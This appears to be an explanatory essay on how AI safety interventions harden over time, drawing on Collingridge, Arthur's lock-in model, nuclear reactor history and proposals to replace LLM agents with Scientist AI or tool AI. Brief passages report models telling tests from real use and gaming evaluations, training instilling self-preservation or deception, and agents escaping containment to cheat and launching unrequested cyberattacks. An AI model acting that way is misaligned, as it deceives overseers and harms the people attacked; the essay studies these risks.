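# AI Safety Interventions That Become Harder Over Time: Coordinating to Leave One Route to AGI for Another

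## What it means for an intervention to become harder

Some measures to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer are much easier to take early than late. The main example is an agreement to abandon one way of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, in favour of another. If a few dozen researchers agree to leave a design alone before they start work on it, they give up only a plan. Once an industry has built its products and data centres around the design, the same agreement means writing those off, and far more people have to consent.

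Biologists coordinated on a smaller scale in 1974. Laboratories had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of the scientists involved feared that this technique, recombinant DNA, might make harmless microbes dangerous. The biochemist Paul Berg brought together seven colleagues that April, and in July eleven scientists signed a letter in *Science* asking researchers to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and concluded that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines.

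Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, attributed the success partly to timing, because the scientists had settled the matter before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form. Berg doubted that the same method would work for embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, where commercial interests and religious or ethical convictions already divided people. The 1974 request was also mild. It covered some experiments for a limited time, and the people who complied could expect to resume them.

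AI developers are in a very different position. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. OpenAI's Stargate project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

Most of that money backs one approach, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. Developers increasingly run LLMs as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their own. Many people in the field expect this line of work to lead to AGI and then to superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at all intellectual tasks. Researchers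 have also proposed other routes, such as copying a human brain into a computer. Another is "brain-like AGI", Steven Byrnes's term for a possible future AI that uses the main learning and motivation principles of the human brain. Byrnes, whose series on the subject opens with *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, argues for choosing between routes early.

### The basic terms

An intervention is a deliberate act meant to change how a technology develops, such as a rule, an agreement, a research programme or a refusal to publish. A research path, or route, is a technical approach to building something, together with the people, tools, money and knowledge devoted to it. The definition includes people and money because a design that employs ten thousand engineers is harder to drop than one that exists only on paper.

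The feasibility of an intervention, F(e, t), is the chance that it succeeds if people make effort e at time t. A research path hardens when it becomes harder to leave or restrict as time passes. F then falls over time for the same effort, so people must make more effort to keep the same chance of success. One common cause is increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Lock-in is the end state, in which no ordinary effort moves people off the path even if another would have been better. The window is the period in which an intervention is still feasible.

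An intervention that becomes harder over time is time-sensitive only if delay reduces its feasibility so much that waiting for better information does more harm than good. Even if a path is quickly becoming harder to abandon, it may be reasonable to wait a year before intervening if research in that year is likely to show that the danger isn't real. This is roughly what happened with the fears about recombinant DNA in 1974. Thirty years and hundreds of millions of experiments later, Berg reported no documented hazard to public health from the technique.

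### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early usually means acting on poor knowledge. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. At first people can change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the harms, but change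 is difficult.

The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. As the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only as people build it, deploy it, scale it up and work it into social and economic life. Those same steps entrench it, because other technologies come to depend on it and must change if it does. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) connects this entrenchment with the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in, and discusses further obstacles that Collingridge described and later writers mostly passed over. One is competition, which leads rival firms or states to put their effort into perfecting the current design and stop exploring alternatives. Another is what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners build for a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful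 supply, and demand rises, which makes the forecast seem correct.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and proposed instead to keep decisions easy to reverse, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon put right. In practice this favours options with low fixed costs, systems of many small units over a few very large ones, and keeping several technical options available at once. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are signs that a decision will be hard to correct. Collingridge found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. He accepted that flexible systems give up economies of scale.

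Croy's main objection is that Collingridge cannot say how much flexibility is worth having. The answer depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge insists nobody can predict early on. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be the reasonable one. Croy's conclusion is weaker than Collingridge's, namely that knowledge of a technology comes gradually and that, while it is scarce, developers should make sure at least some of the options they pursue are corrigible.

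The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute Collingridge's point that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself. Even without a forecast of AI's effects, one can see that a $500 billion building programme will be harder to reverse than a laboratory prototype. But the remedy provides no way to decide how much that difference should count against the benefits of going ahead.

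Bengio and colleagues describe a related modern problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks. But if governments act too early, they may entrench interventions that do not work, a danger that Collingridge's car example does not bring out.

### Differential technological development

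While Collingridge's advice concerns how to develop any one technology, differential technological development concerns the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks* for the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom thought it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least where it needs no rare materials or large factories. But people can influence the speed of development and perhaps the sequence, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons. Bostrom cared about sequence because stopping a technology's further spread becomes extremely hard once many parties share it.

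An agreement to prefer one route to AGI over another applies this policy, and the 2002 paper comes close to discussing such an agreement. Bostrom generally wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He allowed an exception if it mattered that people reach superintelligence by "uploading", which means copying human minds into computers, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

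In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it does not stop the most determined people, and public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Nielsen also raises a more fundamental problem with differential development, which is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but it might tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate because it would help with other risks, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. Anyone who proposes swapping one AGI route for another faces the same problem, because they have to show early on that the favoured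 route is safer.

### Four things that "harder" can mean

People who say that an intervention is becoming harder may have quite different obstacles in mind.

**More people must agree.** Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory that has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct almost anything atom by atom. Most of the underlying research is in the open literature. At first, restraint depends only on that laboratory. Soon it depends on every competent laboratory in the world, and eventually on hostile states and lone individuals. If each party has an independent 95 per cent chance of signing an agreement, the chance that all of them sign is about 60 per cent for ten parties and about 0.6 per cent for a hundred. The true figures will differ because real parties influence one another. Some will follow their neighbours, and others will hold out for a better offer. Some agreements can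 also work without everyone. Bostrom notes that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines.

**Each party gives up more.** In 1974, biologists postponed some recombinant DNA experiments. By 2004, Berg wrote, recombinant DNA dominated biological research and supported an industry that made hormones and vaccines. Even if the number of people involved had stayed the same, each would have given up more by agreeing to the same pause then, because they had patients, employees and shareholders to answer to.

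**Compliance is harder to check.** Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Suppose AI companies promise not to release any model with a certain dangerous ability. The obvious way to verify this is to test models before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become more difficult, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Every company might still be willing to sign the agreement, but each would have more reason to suspect the others of breaking it.

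**What the intervention was meant to prevent has happened and cannot be undone.** In 1939, as Time's *Doomsday* recounts, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that it would not reach Germany. Such a request can only protect results that are still unpublished. The equivalent in AI is the release of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run and alter the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that developers cannot contain a model once its weights are released, and that others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. There may be little time to prevent this. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the best models with downloadable weights less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, an agreement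 to keep a new ability from becoming widely available has to take effect within months of when the ability first appears.

These obstacles need different responses. Governments can compensate a company for abandoned data centres, and better inspection can make compliance somewhat easier to check, but neither measure can recover model weights that thousands of people have copied.

Some obstacles shrink while others grow. Evidence of harm, which Collingridge thought was missing early on, accumulates over time and may make companies and governments willing to accept limits they would once have refused. According to the 2026 safety report, testing became less reliable over the year it covers, but in the same period twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions began to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. Whether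 an agreement among those companies was becoming more or less feasible depends on which of these changes mattered more for that agreement.

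## Nuclear reactors: how one design came to dominate

In the 1950s engineers had several workable designs for a nuclear power station, but within about twenty years most of the world's utilities were ordering the same one, the light-water reactor. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Because ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Reactors moderated with graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, as the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* explains.

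Light-water designs now make up more than four-fifths of the world's operable power reactors. The most common type, the pressurised water reactor, became predominant in the 1970s and is still growing in number, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Eight of the ten latest construction starts in the association's *Reactor Database*, as of November 2026, were light-water reactors.

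In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used this history to illustrate how a possibly inferior technology can take over a market. Cowan attributed the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which developed them for submarines before a civilian market existed.

### From the submarine to the power station

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull and run reliably at sea. The cost of its electricity hardly mattered. Westinghouse built a pressurised water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the *Seawolf*, but had trouble with it and by 1960 had replaced it with a pressurised water reactor.

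On land, no reactor design was dominant yet. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran US nuclear research, started a programme to develop five reactor types. Britain opened Calder Hall, a gas-cooled station with a graphite moderator, in October 1956. France was also building gas-graphite reactors, and Canada was working on heavy-water reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate then, and attributes the later choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology.

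One such factor was haste. The US government wanted a civilian station quickly, partly for prestige, and Rickover's group had a suitable design left over from a cancelled aircraft carrier project, so the AEC gave the group the job. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing power in December 1957. Building it gave Westinghouse and its suppliers a second round of experience at public expense.

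That expense was large. The AEC accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research and development spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s, and around 40 per cent of the AEC's share went on power reactors, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The same study estimates, with much uncertainty, that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as everything the AEC spent on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Neither kind of support was reserved for light-water reactors, but they were best placed to benefit because they were ready to sell.

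The United States subsidised exports of the light-water reactor to Europe. In 1958 it agreed on a joint programme with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and offered up to $135 million in loans, along with enriched fuel, for stations of American design. Utilities in Italy, West Germany and France built light-water reactors under the programme. In the United States, General Electric sold the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey in December 1963 at a fixed price that looked competitive with coal, and Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but they won many orders and learned to build larger plants.

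By 1969, France had built or begun nine gas-graphite reactors, a French design that President Charles de Gaulle valued because it needed no American enriched uranium. The state utility, Électricité de France, thought light water would be cheaper. In November of that year, seven months after de Gaulle resigned, the government dropped the French design in favour of light-water reactors built under American licences. After the oil shock of 1973, it ordered them in large batches. France now has 57 reactors, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, and all of them use pressurised water.

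France's switch shows that a country could still leave a route after fifteen years of work on it. But the French government switched before its main building programme, when it had only nine reactors of the old type to write off, and it chose the design that already dominated in other countries. Switching from light-water to gas-cooled reactors would have meant giving up other countries' experience as well as its own.

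### Arthur's model of competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard account of how a lead like this can become self-sustaining. In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns.

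Let nA and nB be the numbers who have already chosen A and B. An adopter gets a base value a from the naturally preferred technology and a smaller value b from the other, plus a gain r for each earlier adopter of whichever one they choose. Arthur lets the two kinds of adopter have different values, but it is simpler to make them mirror images. With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Adopter's natural preference | Payoff from choosing A | Payoff from choosing B |
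|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 0.1nA | 8 + 0.1nB |
| B | 8 + 0.1nA | 10 + 0.1nB |

For reactors, r stands for what builders learn from each plant, and for the fuel suppliers, trained operators and safety rules that develop around a design. Engineers have similarly built chips and software around today's AI models.

At first everyone follows their own preference. A's lead, nA − nB, goes up by one when someone who prefers A arrives and down by one when someone who prefers B arrives, so it moves like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. This is a random walk. It changes character when the lead grows large enough to outweigh natural preference. Someone who prefers B will choose A once

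b + r·nA > a + r·nB, or nA − nB > (a − b)/r.

With these numbers, the threshold is a lead of 20. Once A leads by 21, even people who prefer B choose A, which increases the lead, so everyone after them chooses A too. The same happens for B if it leads by 21. One technology is certain to take over eventually, but when the two are level, nobody can predict which.

Standard results for such a walk show that the outcome can be settled while market shares still look close. From a level start, it takes an average of 441 adopters for one side or the other to get 21 ahead. If A gets there with the 441st adopter, 231 people have chosen A and 210 have chosen B, so A's share is only about 52 per cent. Smaller leads also make a large difference. If A is ahead by x, its chance of taking over is (21 + x)/42, so a lead of ten raises it from 50 per cent to about 74.

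Reactors fit this random version poorly, because the Navy's programme was hardly a chance event. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described a variant that fits better and called it the most common case in practice. In this variant, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when conditions change, they are already committed to it. In the model, a run of adopters who prefer A is followed by an endless line of adopters who prefer B. With the numbers above, 21 submarine builders in a row who prefer A would be enough to make every electricity company after them choose A too. Each company would be making a sensible choice, but would get 2 less than if everyone before it had chosen B.

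### The rising price of a change

The same payoffs show what it costs to change course. To persuade the next adopter who prefers A to take B, someone must at least make up the difference between the two payoffs:

(a + r·nA) − (b + r·nB) = (a − b) + r(nA − nB).

When the two technologies are level, an adopter who naturally prefers A needs a payment of 2 to choose B, and one who naturally prefers B needs nothing. When A leads by 100, the payments rise to 12 and 8.

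Persuading one adopter does not turn the market, though. Suppose a government wants B to take over and everyone who arrives from now on prefers A. It must pay each of them until B is 20 ahead, at which point B can hold its own. Each payment is 0.1 smaller than the last, because every new user of B narrows the gap. Adding them up gives the whole bill:

| A's lead when the payments start | Payment to the next adopter | Total needed to turn the market |
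|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 20 | 4 | 82 |
| 50 | 7 | 248.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 726 |

Between the first row and the last, the payment to the next adopter rises sixfold and the total bill rises almost 35-fold, because a larger lead means both bigger payments and more people to pay. A government with a budget of 100 could turn the market while A led by 24 or less, but at 25 it would spend the whole budget and fail. A single adopter therefore changes the feasibility of the same effort from certain success to certain failure. Real windows close less abruptly, since nobody knows the payoffs exactly, but a small subsidy that would have worked early may still do nothing later. Arthur drew the same conclusion, and added that a subsidy large enough to revive an excluded technology may drive out the dominant one.

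The model leaves out some costs and remedies. It covers only new adopters, so it omits the cost of scrapping an existing plant. It also assumes that the gains from adoption never run out. Arthur noted that if learning levels off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Finally, the model assumes that nobody owns a technology or can set its price, and its best-known critics start with that assumption.

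### Was it a mistake that anyone could have avoided?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that these effects are often errors that people could have fixed. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice is hard to reverse but does no harm, because the path is as good as any other. In the second, the path turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they chose it. The third is an avoidable mistake, in which people did not take a better path even though it was known and feasible and its benefits exceeded the full cost of arranging the change.

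Liebowitz and Margolis expect such avoidable mistakes to be rare because somebody could usually make money by preventing them. They discuss another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. Adopters who look only at their immediate payoff choose A forever. But an owner of B who understands this can pay early adopters to choose B and recover the money from later ones. The market stays stuck on A only if adopters know almost nothing beyond the next payoff, and somebody else knows that B is better but cannot profit from it.

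Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical evidence is the video recorder. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the VHS tape format as an example of an inferior technology that locked in a market. Liebowitz and Margolis argue instead that buyers preferred VHS, whose cassettes held more tape and could record for longer. Sony had the US market almost to itself for about two years with its rival format, Betamax. VHS machines went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS.

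Liebowitz and Margolis mention nuclear plants only in passing, as one of the alleged cases of a wrong choice. Their test depends on what people knew at the time, and in the mid-1950s people did not know which reactor design was best. The AEC was paying for five types partly because it could not tell. Pressurised water was a reasonable choice for submarines, and choosing it for Shippingport was faster. If those early decisions were mistakes, nobody could have identified most of them at the time.

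People knew more by the time France switched in 1969, but much of the evidence came from designs that had received very unequal amounts of development. Cowan reports that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies", and Arthur expected history to contain discarded technologies that might have been better given equal development. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of claim "hypothetical path dependence" and object that nobody can prove or disprove it, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned on the other path. The available experience with gas-cooled reactors is unfavorable. Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor for Dungeness B in 1965, but the plant produced no electricity until 1983. The gas-cooled Fort St Vrain plant in Colorado ran poorly and closed in 1989 after about ten years of commercial service. But first attempts at a design often go badly,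 and a design that few people build never gets far beyond first attempts. This record is therefore consistent with gas-cooled reactors being worse or merely behind in development.

The Soviet Union's choices are some evidence against the view that American luck decided everything. It developed its own pressurised water reactors without American export loans, and Russia still builds them. The design's merits might explain this, but the Soviet navy, like the American one, wanted compact reactors for submarines, so the two countries' histories are less independent than they look.

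The argument that profit will correct a bad choice is weaker for reactors than for video recorders. Liebowitz and Margolis would predict that a technology's owners subsidise early adopters, and General Electric and Westinghouse did sell stations at a loss, but the design they subsidised was already ahead. Governments paid for much of the development and chose between designs partly for military and diplomatic reasons. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets but allowed that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

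If one reactor design is less likely to release radiation, much of the benefit goes to people who live nearby, and the reactor's owner cannot easily charge them for it. The cap on accident liability gave buyers even less reason to pay extra for safety. Liebowitz and Margolis list missing markets and people not yet born among the possible causes of avoidable lock-in. They answer that losses prompt people to look for better arrangements, and that problems private action cannot fix may not be fixable at all. This is a fair warning against assuming that a government would have chosen better, but it gives little reason to expect a market to choose the safer reactor.

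### Canada's heavy-water reactors

Canada kept to a different route. Scientists there had worked on heavy water during the war, and the country had uranium but no enrichment industry, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium suited it. A small power station, the first of the type later known as CANDU, began operating in 1962. Operators can refuel a CANDU while it is running, whereas a light-water plant must shut down to refuel. The IAEA counts 17 reactors in Canada, all CANDUs, with a total capacity of 12,714 megawatts. Romania's two reactors are also CANDUs, and most of India's reactors use its own version of the design.

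These heavy-water reactors were a working alternative to light water for decades, while most other countries chose differently. One of India's units, Kaiga 4, had the fifth-highest load factor (actual output relative to rated capacity) of any reactor in the world in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's database. Heavy water was not necessarily the better choice for every country, since one that already had cheap enriched uranium had less to gain from avoiding it.

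Arthur's 1983 paper describes a similar case in cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. Differences in fuel supply likewise kept more than one reactor design in use. In the model, a country with a strong enough reason to prefer B has a large gap between its base values for A and B, so A needs a much bigger lead before that country adopts it. Canada also had a government-owned company to develop the design and a large public utility in Ontario to buy it, so Canadian engineers could keep learning from each new plant regardless of what other countries built.

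That support had to continue for the route to stay competitive. The number of heavy-water reactors worldwide has fallen in recent years, although India began building another, Kaiga 5, in March 2026. Construction of a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor started at Darlington, Ontario, in June 2026. It will be Canada's first light-water power reactor and will run on enriched uranium.

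## Language-model agents: a route already taken

Canada chose heavy-water reactors before it had another reactor industry to give up. AI developers are in a much worse position to switch routes, because nearly all the leading companies already build LLM agents. They train these agents first on human writing, then with rewards for giving answers that people like and for completing tasks.

Two proposals from early 2025 would take the industry off this route. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose using a new way of training to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent AGI and companies to build controllable tools, and his plan relies mostly on rules.

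### A system that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio helped develop deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs. He and his colleagues see a danger in both stages of current training. In the first, a network learns to imitate people and may pick up human aims, such as self-preservation, along with human language. The second rewards results, which favours whatever behaviour scores well, including deception. Either way, the system may end up pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

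The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could only report probabilities. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it prefers one state of the world to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a weather model that its makers score only on accuracy has no preference between rain and sunshine.

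The original design has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that might explain the data, and an "inference machine" answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory's weight in the average is proportional to

P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The first factor favours simplicity, and halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The second factor measures how well the theory fits the data.

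Averaging makes the system cautious. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a proposed action a 40 per cent chance of causing harm while the other gives it no chance. The average is 20 per cent, enough to block the action under any sensible safety rule. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the second would report no danger.

Human writing is awkward data for such a system because people lie and make mistakes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with this in a revised design that has three stages:

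1. Software labels the sources. If a blogger writes that a drug works, the training data record that this blogger made the claim on that date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, including whether the drug works. It can draw on another network, the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements, much as a sketch of a proof can raise one's confidence in a theorem.
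3. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The most important rule is that developers must never reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. If they published each version's forecasts of real elections and kept the most accurate version, they might end up with one whose forecasts swayed voters. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed set of data. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer some effects to others.

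From these conditions Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The Predictors that random starting settings could produce can be grouped by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were a hundred, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

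According to the paper, R should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many false answers that fit together. A random error might make one dangerous action look safe, but hiding a long plan requires consistent reassurances across many questions. Rarity alone is weak evidence, though. A random network that can translate French is also extremely rare, yet training finds one because every improvement in its French reduces its error. The argument therefore depends mainly on C, that is, on whether anything in training rewards deception in the same way. The rule against rewarding consequences removes the most obvious way this could happen. Deception could still be accidentally linked to some feature that training favours, but the proof assumes that any such link is weak.

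The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that people might build on top of the Predictor. It sets requirements for the labelling software but gives no finished method for meeting them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had only tried the proposed methods for generating theories in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models.

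Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026 LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. It planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). By late 2026 Scientist AI was supported by a detailed mathematical argument and government money, but there was no finished system that a company could adopt.

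LawZero plans to make its first product a guardrail for other companies' agents. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the risk were too high. This would make the present route safer without requiring anyone to leave it. The 2025 plan proposed building an early guardrail by retraining an existing frontier model, which would be ready sooner but offer weaker safety assurances. LawZero is also researching ways to extend Scientist AI into agents, as it explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If LawZero succeeds, it could therefore support the agent industry as easily as replace it.

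### Tools instead of AGI

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. AI that lacks at least one of these can be a tool. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. A system that knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions would also count as a tool.

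In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre accepts that a system with two of the three properties is riskier than a system with only one and needs careful management. Developers could also combine several limited systems into a more capable whole, if people could follow what passed between the parts. If a tool acts on its own, its makers should have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill people. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, but engineers can currently produce such proofs only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

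Aguirre would enforce the boundary in four ways. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and cap how much of it companies could use to train and run a system. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt from this. The most capable systems would need extensive proof of safety before anyone built them, and weaker ones would face lighter rules.

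The main drawback is delay. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would come later if researchers had only tools to help them. But the essay claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" overall, and that people could still build AGI later if they learned to do it safely. If they built it before then and it proved disastrous, they couldn't be sure of undoing it.

By late 2026, this plan was in some ways further along than Scientist AI, since many of the tools already existed. But the boundary had become harder to hold. In March 2025, Aguirre described autonomy as the property that lagged behind and noted that companies were putting vast resources into it. Eighteen months later, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated to launch cyberattacks that nobody requested. When Aguirre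 wrote, governments could have concentrated on stopping companies from adding more autonomy, but now they would have to make companies remove some of it from products that customers already use.

### Chips, software and skills

The physical equipment behind today's AI looks like the biggest obstacle to changing course. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea may succeed because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are better.

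Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the main ingredients by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran the networks too slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary arithmetic, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later researchers managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

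Chipmakers and programmers then designed their products around neural networks, which made rival ideas more expensive to try. According to Hooker, a new chip took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so a researcher with an unusual idea could rarely expect a chip that suited it. Arthur's model describes this kind of increasing return.

The investment has grown since Hooker wrote. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $4.73 billion in November 2020. Six years later it reported $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

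Yet most of this equipment could serve either proposal. Scientist AI would also consist of neural networks and need the same arithmetic. LawZero announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing it. Aguirre expects an industry of tools to need huge numbers of specialised chips, even under a cap. Hooker's lottery would seriously hinder a design that needed a different kind of arithmetic, but neither proposal needs one.

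Much of the staff's knowledge would transfer too. Engineers who can prepare data, train large networks and keep thousands of chips working together would be useful to LawZero. Those who specialise in rewarding agents for long tasks would have more to relearn. In October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed researchers at those companies directly. An engineer can change jobs within months, faster than a company can earn back the cost of a data centre.

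### Revenue, investors and rivals

The money that companies hope to earn with the chips is much harder to redirect. Aguirre expects AI companies to seek a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour. A tool that advises a worker saves only part of the salary that an employer could save by having an agent do the job instead. Even if a data centre could switch from agents to Scientist AI with little rebuilding, its owner might then be unable to repay the loans that financed it.

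Investors have already paid for the expected profits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. If giving up agents reduced that value by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $175 billion, more than twice what the sale raised. In Arthur's model, the payment needed to move people off a technology grows with the technology's lead. For a listed company, the share price roughly indicates how large that payment would have to be.

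The loss would also fall on people who did not choose the route. Private backers can agree to accept lower returns in exchange for safety, but once a company's shares trade publicly, anyone may own them, including pension funds whose managers have a duty to their members. A government that ordered a switch would have to compensate these owners or defend its decision not to.

Competition also discourages companies from giving up agents, because a company that did so alone would lose customers to the others and might achieve nothing for safety. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries, which see AI as a source of military advantage, and conclude that only global coordination can relieve it. They also mention a cause that money cannot fix, which is that developers want to believe they are doing good and may overlook evidence that they are not.

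But if all companies stopped selling agents together, each would largely keep its place in the market, although the market might be smaller. They would still lose revenue, even under a perfectly enforced agreement, and would still be tempted to break the agreement.

### Would tools stay tools?

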